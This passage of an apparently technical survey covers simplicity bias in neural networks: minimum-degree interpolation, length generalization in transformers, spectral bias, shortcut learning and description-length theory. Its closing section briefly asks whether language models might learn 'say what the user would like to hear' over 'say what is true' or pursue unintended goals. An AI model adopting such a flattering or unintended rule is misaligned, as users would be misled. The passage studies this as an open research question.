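In the earlier example of two switches, where the second is always at +1 in training, the rule selects x₁ over x₁x₂. If instead x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the target is x₁ + x₂, then 2x₁ also fits the training data. The rule still selects x₁ + x₂, because its squared weights add up to 2, while the squared weight of 2x₁ is 4.

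The three voters make a more interesting case. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, or

x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Multiplying both sides by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃. On the training data, the product of three votes is therefore interchangeable with an expression of degree two. Substituting that expression into the majority formula gives the minimum-degree interpolator:

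(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Majority | Minimum-degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both −1 (unseen) | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both −1 (unseen) | −1 | −1 | −3 |

When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the formula reduces to 2x₃ − 1, so its sign matches voter 3's vote. If voter 3 votes +1, the formula gives +1, which is wrong because the other two voters form a majority for −1. If voter 3 votes −1, the sign is right but the value is −3 instead of −1. Anyone who knows the target and the missing combinations can work out these errors before training.

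### What the proofs and experiments cover

Abbe and colleagues proved the rule for random features models, which approximate very wide networks. These models have one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. When the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

This favors low degrees because any one high-degree product has little weight in a random unit. With d inputs, the average squared weight of a product of k inputs in such a unit is of order 1/dᵏ. Giving that product a weight of c in the output therefore requires squared output weights that sum to about c²dᵏ. As with waves on a circle, training minimizes a sum in which each product's squared weight is divided by a number similar to an eigenvalue.

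In the two-switch example, x₂ is always +1 in the training data and the target is x₁x₂, so the function (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂ fits the data for any a. If the penalty on a degree-k term is exactly dᵏ times its squared coefficient, where d is the number of inputs, the total penalty is (1 − a)²d + a²d², which is lowest at a = 1/(d + 1). Leakage is the share a that remains on the higher-degree product. Here it is about 6% with 15 inputs and 1% with 100.

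The theorem applies in the limit of many inputs and many random units. The target must be sparse, meaning it depends on a fixed number of inputs while the total grows, and the activation must respond to products of every degree up to that fixed number. ReLU responds only weakly to products of three, five or any larger odd number of inputs, so a weaker form of the rule holds for it. In one experiment, x₀ was always +1 and the target was x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅. A ReLU model replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as the rule predicts, but gave x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₃x₄x₅ equal weight.

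Two further theorems cover linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation, trained on a linear target with one input frozen at +1. One applies to networks in which each input has its own chain of weights, and the other to two-layer fully connected networks with certain starting weights. In both, the frozen input's weight in the learned function shrinks toward zero as the starting weights get smaller. This happens because a frozen input has the same effect as an added constant, and the constant term in the last layer learns that effect before the other parameters have moved far. If the target gives the frozen input a weight of w, the network's output is off by about 2w when that input changes to −1.

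None of these theorems covers transformers, but Abbe and colleagues tested encoder-only transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, with 15 inputs. They trained on every permitted combination and ran each experiment ten times. The learned functions were very close to the minimum-degree interpolators.

For one target, x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, the training data included only inputs with x₀x₁x₂ = 1. On those inputs x₀x₁ equals x₂, and the other products simplify in the same way, so the rule gives x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. On every withheld input, this is the negative of the correct answer.

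Another target was the sum of all fifteen products of three neighboring inputs, with the inputs arranged in a circle. Training omitted every case in which x₀, x₁ and x₂ were all −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is off by 8 in those cases, which make up an eighth of all inputs, so its average squared error over all inputs is 64/8 = 8. The transformers' average squared error was 8.14. This target depends on all of its inputs, so the rule can hold for targets that are not sparse.

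### Inputs longer than those in training

Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. Abbe and colleagues model an input's length as the number of its entries equal to −1, since a +1 leaves a product unchanged, much like an empty position. The training data contain only inputs with at most r entries equal to −1. They proved that, for any target function, exactly one function of degree r or less matches it on all of these inputs.

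For parity we can write this function out. If s inputs are −1, their product is (−1)ˢ, which equals (1 − 2)ˢ. The binomial theorem expands this to

1 − 2·C(s, 1) + 4·C(s, 2) − 8·C(s, 3) + …,

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from s. The minimum-degree interpolator stops at the term with C(s, r). This makes no difference when s is at most r, because all the later terms are zero. With just one more −1 than in training, however, the missing term is 2^(r+1) in size. If training covers up to two −1s, the rule gives 7 for an input with three, where the correct answer is −1. The sign is always wrong at this first step beyond the training length.

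Averaged over all combinations of inputs, the exact interpolator's squared error for a parity of k inputs is at least C(k − 1, r)². With 15 inputs and training on combinations with at most ten −1s, this is more than a million, whereas always answering zero gives an error of 1. Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary network with four hidden layers on this task. As they lowered the limit on −1s in training, the network learned less of the full product and more low-degree products. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the network's errors were as large as the exact interpolator's.

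The same bias can speed up learning when the available data include inputs with any number of −1s. Abbe and colleagues trained a network first on inputs with few −1s and gradually introduced the rest, so that each stage added products of slightly higher degree. The network learned a parity of 30 inputs this way, whereas ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, that if the target depends on later positions that are constant in training, the minimum-degree interpolator ignores those positions and must be wrong on some longer inputs.

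A different architecture can avoid this by changing which functions count as simple. Chen and colleagues analyzed a simplified form of attention that depends only on positions. When each position has its own learned code, the network in effect has a separate weight for every pair of positions, and the weights for pairs beyond the training length end up at zero. When attention depends only on the distance between two positions, a weight learned on short inputs also applies to later positions. This second network succeeds exactly when the target depends only on distances that appeared in training. Both networks follow a minimum-degree rule, but with building blocks other than products of single inputs.

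A few long examples can also help. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to add three-digit numbers may ignore every digit after the third, and that a handful of five-digit examples would rule out that solution.

### Exceptions to the rule

Large learning rates increase leakage. Abbe and colleagues trained the network with four hidden layers on x₀x₁, leaving out the case where both inputs are −1. The minimum-degree interpolator of the remaining cases is x₀ + x₁ − 1. As the learning rate rose, the share of x₀x₁ in the learned function grew, but it stayed below one half at every rate that allowed stable training.

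Leakage was also noticeable at moderate learning rates, both in this network and in mean-field networks, which are two-layer networks scaled so that their hidden units change substantially during training. Unlike in the random features model, adding irrelevant inputs didn't reduce the leakage. The theorem's limit of many inputs is therefore a poor guide to networks that learn features.

The rule can also fail when the target uses nearly all the available inputs. When there were only four inputs, one of them frozen at +1, and the target was their parity, a transformer almost recovered the full parity. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought its answers close to those of the minimum-degree interpolator.

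Causal attention, which most language models use, lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested it on products of two out of 16 inputs, where one of the two was always +1 in training. They ran the tests with and without position embeddings, which give the network explicit information about each input's position.

| Target | Frozen input | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
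|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₈ | x₈ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |

If the leakage is a and the frozen input changes to −1, the network outputs (1 − 2a) times the other input. The correct answer is −1 times the other input, so the sign is wrong unless a exceeds one half. It does in only one case in the table, and even there the answer is a tenth of the correct size. Still, the rule can't predict such a network's output without accounting for the positions of the inputs.

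The most serious exception concerns inputs with more than two values. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 and 1, using only cases in which at least one of the two inputs was 1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits these data, as before. But the transformer learned a function of degree four, very close to

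(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2.

For inputs of −1, 0 and 1, this complicated-looking function equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so a function can have a high degree and still be easy to describe. With a learning rate ten times lower, the transformer hadn't settled on a function after six million steps, and it didn't appear to be approaching the minimum-degree interpolator.

Random features models can also depart from the rule on such inputs. Pushkin and colleagues considered a target function that always equals 1. In training, x₁ is always 1 and the other inputs take at least three values. With the activation (1 + x)², the model learns 0.4x₁ + 0.6 instead of the constant 1, so it would return −0.2 at x₁ = −2.

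They proved that the rule holds again for random features models with many inputs if the possible values are encoded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the simplest case of this encoding. They also proved a version of the rule for ordinary numbers, with a polynomial activation and random weights close to zero. As with spectral bias, which functions count as simple depends on how the inputs are represented.

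### Shortest programs instead of lowest degrees

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that doesn't follow the minimum-degree rule on ordinary yes/no inputs and gets the right answer. The target was the logical AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. Half of the training examples were all ones, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, the single 0 was among the last five bits instead.

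The minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on bits that never change in training. It would output 1 on every test input, which is correct only for the half that are all ones. The transformer was correct on 100% of the test inputs.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how easily a transformer can carry out each rule. Attention can search all earlier positions for a 0 in a single step, whereas ignoring the last five positions would take extra computation and wouldn't improve the fit to the training data. They report that ordinary fully connected networks don't behave this way.

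They make "easy for a transformer" precise with a small programming language called RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L programs can't contain loops or do arithmetic on positions. They hypothesize that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data, and that it will work on longer inputs if that program does. The AND of all bits takes one line. The hypothesis might also explain the function that Pushkin and colleagues found, since taking a minimum is one of the language's basic operations.

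Zhou and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, using transformers with causal attention.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Good far beyond the training length |
| Copying text without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
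| Sorting | Yes | Good at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying text with repeated symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition | No | No better than chance with five extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five extra tokens |

They also changed the format of the difficult tasks so that short programs could solve them. For addition, they wrote the answer from the last digit to the first and labeled matching digits. Most networks could then add 50-digit numbers after training on numbers of just over 40 digits. For parity, the network wrote down a running result after each 1, and every run trained up to length 40 was perfect at length 50. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, requiring intermediate steps that no short program could produce made the network worse. These results are stronger evidence than the original seven tasks because the hypothesis predicted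 how changing the format would affect performance.

Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND example is a boundary case because the target uses every input. In their experiments, the minimum-degree rule applied again once there were enough irrelevant inputs. Zhou and colleagues agree that the two sets of results are consistent, and neither group claims that its rule always applies.

The minimum-degree rule predicts the exact output on each missing combination, but it applies only to functions with a fixed number of inputs. The program rule covers inputs of any length and takes the transformer's structure into account. However, finding the shortest program is probably intractable, and Zhou and colleagues can't predict how far beyond the training length a network will succeed.

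Later work made the program rule more formal using C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that, under an idealized training procedure, transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express.

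Experiments agree well with this. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports on transformers trained to recognize patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns that C-RASP can express and fell for the others as the strings got longer. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), C-RASP cannot express tasks that reduce to parity or to remembering the most recent of several stored symbols, and transformers fail on them in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account known.

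But the idealized theorem doesn't give a bound on how long the training inputs must be, and Yang and colleagues proved that in general no algorithm can compute such a bound. Suppose we know only that the correct program has at most a certain size. Two programs within that limit may agree on all strings up to some length and disagree on a longer one. The length needed to tell all such programs apart grows faster than any computable function of the size limit, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. This holds for a perfect learner that sees every string up to the chosen length.

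Real transformers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, which makes the problem easier. For this case, Yang and colleagues proved that training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are enough, and that some programs need strings that long. Succeeding on strings twice as long as those in training therefore doesn't guarantee success on strings ten times as long.

### Preserving higher-degree terms

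If we know something about the target's structure, we can build it into training. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a sum of products of three neighboring inputs, and penalized changes in its output when the inputs were reordered. With this penalty, the transformer recovered most of the missing product x₀x₁x₂, and its average error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty covered every reordering, including many that change the target, so the assumption helped even though it was only approximate.

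*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) builds the structure into the attention layers by adding a mask, a table of adjustable numbers that strengthen or weaken attention between each pair of positions. The mask's starting values reflect which inputs should interact. For the majority vote, the mask makes the network less likely to use the pairwise interactions that the minimum-degree interpolator uses, and more likely to weigh the three votes evenly.

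| Target | Ordinary transformer, unseen inputs | With mask, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0% correct | 100% correct |
| Majority of three | 60% correct | 100% correct |
| Sum of products of three neighbors | 4% correct | 99% correct |

The ordinary transformers' results fit the minimum-degree rule, which implies 0% accuracy on the product and 50% on the majority vote, although accuracy on the vote varied widely between runs. Ma and colleagues also tried the target x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀. The exact minimum-degree interpolator would have an average squared error of 19.25 on the unseen inputs. The ordinary transformer's error was 14.98, and the mask reduced it to 5.44. If leakage were equal for all three products, these errors would correspond to leakage of about 12% without the mask and 47% with it, so the mask only partly overcame the bias.

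Masks with random starting values didn't help, so the improvement came from the structure and not from the extra parameters. Setting the network's ordinary attention weights to produce the same pattern at the start also helped little, because training usually erased it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the designer already knows which inputs should interact, and that this is much less clear for language than for logic or arithmetic.

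Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, got a transformer to recover a high-degree rule without such a mask. The data came from a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update repeatedly. A cell's next value is the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray removed the answer for one of them from the training signal wherever that pattern occurred. The minimum-degree interpolator gets the missing pattern wrong. Gray proved that several similarity-based methods do too, because every pattern that differs from the missing one in a single cell has the opposite answer.

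Gray trained the transformer to predict four steps in a row, feeding each prediction into the next. It recovered the missing answer in 8 of 80 runs with short training, and in 47 of 60 with longer training on patterns that had failed at first. On a related rule with wider neighborhoods, it succeeded in all ten runs when it predicted several steps and in none when it predicted only one.

This is consistent with the minimum-degree rule, which concerns cases where the data leave the answer open. A wrong guess for the missing pattern changes later cells, many of which the training signal covers. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step of data leaves the missing answer undetermined, while two steps determine it.

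## When the simplest fit is not the intended rule

The minimum-degree rule and spectral bias are both forms of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions. This tendency helps on unfamiliar inputs if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, and hurts if another rule that fits is simpler. To tell which case applies to a real model, we need a way to measure how simple its function is.

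### Frequencies in image classifiers

Since a full Fourier decomposition isn't practical for images, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues estimated the frequencies of image classifiers in two indirect ways.

One method extends a test by Rahaman and colleagues that adds a wave to the training labels. For each image, it moves some probability from the correct class to the others, by an amount that varies as a sine wave with the length of the image's pixel vector. A network that has learned this wave predicts the altered labels of new images better than their true labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given wave more readily.

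The other method uses unmodified training data. It blends one test image into another, records the network's class probabilities at 50 to 100 points along the way, and calculates what share of their variation lies above a fixed frequency. In more accurate CIFAR-10 networks, this share was larger on paths between images of different classes and smaller on paths between images of the same class. This held whether the improvement in accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more data, altered copies of the training images, or training on another network's outputs.

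In ImageNet models, frequencies between classes again rose during training, but frequencies within classes fell in some architectures and rose in others. Frequencies within a class were higher when its images were more varied.

A good classifier's output should therefore change little within a class and sharply at the boundary between classes, which requires high frequencies as well as low ones. A single average frequency for the whole function would hide this difference. The results also don't establish how frequency affects performance after a distribution shift, because the accuracy figures come from ordinary test images.

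### Simplicity and robustness in CLIP

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested models on images from a shifted distribution. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on CIFAR-10. In two versions of the model, they replaced the ReLU activation with smoother variants to strengthen the simplicity bias.

When Chang and colleagues made the activation smoother, an existing measure, based on how much the output changes along a path between two images, barely changed. For the smaller model, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. They instead divided the model's sensitivity to coarse image patterns by its sensitivity to fine detail, and this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The ratio measures frequency inside the image, not the frequency of the classifier's function.

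The table compares accuracy with ReLU and with one of the smoother activations. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets for the same ten classes. The last row gives accuracy on adversarial images made with the model's gradients.

| Test images | Smaller model, ReLU | Smaller model, smoother | Larger model, ReLU | Larger model, smoother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
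| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD attack) | 41.2% | 26.6% | 33.9% | 22.7% |

A stronger bias helped slightly on the new test sets but made the models much more vulnerable to this attack and to most other gradient-based attacks. This may be because separating adversarial images requires a more complicated boundary. A forecast about "robustness" in general is therefore too broad, since the same change to a model can improve one kind and reduce another.

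The best amount of smoothing also varied by dataset, and Chang and colleagues identified it from the test results. The evidence is weaker for wildlife-camera photographs. On the shifted ones, a transformer version of CLIP scored 24.7 with its original settings and about 26.6 whether the researchers strengthened or weakened the bias.

### Simple continuations of time series

Chronos is a family of forecasting models that convert a time series into tokens and predict the next ones, much as a language model does. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* tests whether larger versions are more biased toward simple continuations. Each test series began as a straight line or a single sine wave. One continuation extended this pattern, and the other also added new waves to it. The difference in complexity was the number of bits needed to specify the frequency,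 height and starting point of every added wave. For example, if these take 4, 3 and 3 bits, two added waves make the continuation 20 bits more complex.

With no difference in complexity, the two continuations were identical, so neither could get a higher probability. With a very large difference, every model gave the simple one a higher probability. In between, the largest Chronos model did so more often than the smaller ones. The experimenters adjusted the noise and other settings along with the complexity, so the comparison between model sizes is more informative than the exact percentages.

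A fast wave takes as many bits to describe as a slow one, so simplicity here doesn't mean low frequency. The same paper describes a separate bias toward low frequencies, which depends on how many consecutive values a model reads as one unit. Chronos-Bolt, a later Chronos design, largely missed the faster of two waves when it read 16 values at a time, but captured it when it read one at a time. Missing fast variation does little harm if the variation is mostly noise, but in chaotic systems that variation can determine what happens next. The original Chronos, which reads single values, forecast such systems more accurately than Chronos-Bolt, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

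### A bias that exists before training

Gradient descent is not the only source of simplicity bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined networks with random weights and no training at all. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and calculated the average frequency of its output,

Σₖ k·f̂(k) / Σₖ f̂(k),

where f̂(k) is the amount of frequency k. They also measured the degree of the polynomials needed to describe the output and how well a standard algorithm could compress it. The three measures agreed closely.

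Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Weight size matters because, in a single unit, sin(ax) oscillates faster as a grows, while max(ax, 0) only gets steeper. Residual connections lowered complexity, while multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised it. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and width did not affect complexity.

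The complexity of the untrained networks was also related to what they learned. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum's remainder after division by M was at most M/2. With a smaller M, the label changes more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it failed on new examples, even though it could fit the training data perfectly. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the experimenters tuned a multiplier in front of the activation, using larger multipliers when the label changed more often.

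Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias, whose random versions contained all frequencies equally. It did worse, and they found it practically useless. Matching the target's complexity wasn't always enough, since some activation functions failed regardless of the multiplier.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design the activation function. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop changed the activation to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, a search starting from ReLU produced a function very similar to GELU, and accuracy hardly improved. When the network instead had to predict each image's class number as a quantity, using the same images, new activations helped considerably, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

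The new activations also helped on tabular data, where a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, they closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On modular addition, a network with a learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as a ReLU network.

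Weakening the simplicity bias may also help language models. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small model to find training examples whose loss stayed high early in training, then showed these examples more often to four larger models. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They attribute the gain to weakening the bias, but extra training on difficult problems could help for other reasons.

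### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but not after the distribution changes. If the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, simplicity bias favors it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) was an early demonstration of how strong this effect can be.

They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. One feature in their artificial data was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. The other 49 features alternated between the classes in five bands, so each needed four cuts. Any one feature was enough to identify the class perfectly.

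To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones together had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features. The networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent.

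In another dataset, the simple feature could identify the class only 95% of the time, while each of the complex, seven-band features could identify it every time. The networks still used only the simple feature, so this bias reduced their accuracy to about 95% even on new data from the same distribution.

Image networks behaved similarly when each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Combining several networks or training on adversarial examples did not make networks use the complex features. These datasets put the simple and complex cues in separate places, which natural images rarely do. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to real data.

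Changing the activation can change which cue a network uses. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits next to a colored band, with labels that depended on both the digit and the color. With a small multiplier in front of the activation, the networks relied more on color. They relied on the digit most at a medium multiplier and less at larger ones.

In the 2025 study, Teney and colleagues combined digits and photographs from ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance. An activation function designed for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the digits. Designing this function required examples in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which cue was the shortcut.

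### The length of a rule and the cost of its errors

The amount of training data can also determine which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. One part of the description specifies a rule, and the other corrects the rule's errors. With N training examples, the expected total is

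L + N·c,

where L is the length of the rule in bits and c is the average number of bits per label once the rule is known. A label to which the rule gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. For a yes/no label, a cue that is right about 95% of the time costs about 0.3 bits per example if its stated probabilities are accurate.

Suppose three rules are available. A shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.30 bits per example. The robust rule, which works everywhere, takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per example. A third rule identifies which training environment an input comes from, such as which hospital produced a scan, then uses cues that hold only there. It takes 5,000 bits plus 0.01 per example.

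| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 bits | 1,050 bits | 5,010 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 1,500 bits | 5,100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 bits | 51,000 bits | 15,000 bits |

Two rules have the same total description length when the difference in their own lengths equals N, the number of examples, times the difference in their encoding lengths per example. The robust rule overtakes the shortcut at 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples, and the environment-specific rule overtakes the robust one at 4,000/0.04 = 100,000. The robust rule has the shortest total only between these two points, so more data first improves performance in a new environment and then harms it.

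More varied training data can widen this window by making the shortcut less reliable. If the shortcut then needs 0.50 bits per example, the robust rule gives the shortest total description starting at 2,000 examples. A more reliable shortcut narrows the window and can eliminate it. If the shortcut needs only 0.055 bits per example, it gives a shorter description than the robust rule until after the environment-specific rule has become shorter than both, so the robust rule never gives the shortest description.

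Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help by shortening the description of the robust rule. In the example, cutting it from 1,000 bits to 300 would let the robust rule replace the shortcut after only 800 examples. But if pretraining also cut the environment-specific rule from 5,000 bits to 1,000, that rule would replace the robust one after 17,500 examples instead of 100,000.

To test the theory, the researchers had to measure the length of each rule as a network would learn it. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra bits needed to encode new labels before the networks had learned the rule. If a network needs one extra bit for each of the first 1,000 labels and none after that, the rule's length is 1,000 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

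They then trained networks on images with several features to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's color was a shortcut, and a small pattern at the edge of the image was an environment-specific cue. By scrambling one feature at a time, they found the number of training examples at which the networks began to rely more on one feature than another. Across different levels of noise and numbers of edge patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were close to the observed values.

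This is strong evidence that the theory can predict which cue a network will use, at least in this setting. However, the networks switched between cues gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. Near a switching point, a network may use both cues, and the theory doesn't predict in what proportion. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate feature, but real features often overlap.

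### Failures without a simpler shortcut

A model can fail after a shift even when the shortcut it uses is no simpler than the intended rule. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the intended feature is easy to use and always predicts the label correctly, while the misleading feature does so only sometimes. A typical case is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Even linear classifiers relied on the background.

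Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of imbalance. The statistical kind affects gradient descent that stops after a limited time. Suppose the animal's shape is recorded as +1 for cows and −1 for camels, the background as +2 for grass and −2 for sand, and the two agree in 90% of the images. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each one in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. This average is 1 for shape and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 for background. The background's weight is then multiplied by a value twice as large as the shape's, so the background has 3.2 times as much influence. Further training reduces the background's influence, but ordinary training may stop before it is gone.

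The geometric kind remains however long training lasts. Gradient descent on these tasks ends with the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin. Real animals vary in shape, so separating thousands of them by shape alone takes larger weights than separating a few. A classifier can use smaller weights if it separates the common combinations of animal and background by background and uses shape mainly to correct the rare ones. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers ignore the background in tasks this easy if neither imbalance is present.

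*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that networks learn features unrelated to the label along with the useful ones, and then fail when the unrelated features change. The researchers first trained a network to reproduce the internal representations of another network that generalized to shifted data, but the copy still failed to generalize.

ReLU units can make a network depend on a feature that does not distinguish the classes. Suppose images of cats and dogs are equally bright on average. In a linear classifier, the cat images increase the weight on brightness, the dog images decrease it, and the two effects cancel. But a ReLU unit that is active only for cats receives no gradient from the dog images, so the effect of the cat images is not canceled. The unit's output then depends on brightness as well as on cat features. This does little harm while brightness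 stays in its usual range, but a change in lighting can alter the prediction.

Such contamination is a problem for the description-length theory. An irrelevant feature makes a rule longer without reducing its errors, so the shortest description would leave it out. The theory may still predict which of several informative cues a network relies on, but it can't fully explain what networks learn.

Simplicity bias can also do harm when the data contain no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model may do worse on a group of examples that is more complex for that model, even with equal amounts of data from each group. The average error then rises if the harder group becomes more common after training.

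### Choosing a measure before the test

If we call a rule the simplest because a network learned it, we can't test the claim that networks learn simple rules or use it to predict what they will learn. Shah and colleagues avoided this by counting the pieces of each boundary before training to measure simplicity.

The choice of simplicity measure matters because different measures often give different results. The AND of 20 bits, for example, has a high degree but a one-line RASP-L program. A single fast wave has a high frequency but takes few bits to describe. In CLIP, smoothing the activation changed one measure but not another. With so many measures available, researchers can usually find one afterward by which the learned rule was the simpler one.

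One difficulty is knowing which features to compare. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that "features" had no general, rigorous definition, so earlier studies relied on partly artificial images whose features were easy to separate. They define the term for networks with one hidden layer. For larger networks on natural data, Teney and colleagues say that predicting whether an architecture suits a dataset before training on it is still an open problem.

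Marty and colleagues' measure comes closest to meeting this need, since it doesn't depend on how the network behaves when the cues compete. But it requires a list of candidate rules and training data that isolate each one, so it can't be used to predict that a network will use a shortcut nobody has thought of.

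## What the results say about learned behaviors in language models

Developers want to know whether a language model will stay honest, refuse dangerous requests or pursue an unintended goal in situations its training didn't cover. For image networks, Marty and colleagues could list the candidate rules in advance. For honesty, one candidate might be "say what is true" and another "say what the user would like to hear". These two rules produce the same answer whenever the user would like to hear the truth.

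Theorems about spectral bias and approximation need a stated set of inputs, a target that gives each input a correct output, and a measure of the target's simplicity. A list of rules isn't enough to supply these. Frequency, for example, requires a distance between inputs. Adding "not" to a question changes four characters and can reverse the answer, while translating the whole question may leave the answer unchanged. Honesty depends on what information the model has as well as on the text. "The bridge is safe" is an honest answer unless the model has information to the contrary.

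A language model has a neural tangent kernel, and with enough computing power one could evaluate it for any two prompts. Applying the formula of Canatar and colleagues would also require the kernel's eigenfunctions over some distribution of texts, the amount of each eigenfunction in the target behavior, and a reason to think the kernel stays fixed during training. Nobody has supplied these for honesty, refusal or the pursuit of a goal. Experiments with transformers on yes/no inputs avoid this problem because the experimenter specifies every input and its correct answer.

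### The dispute over levels of description

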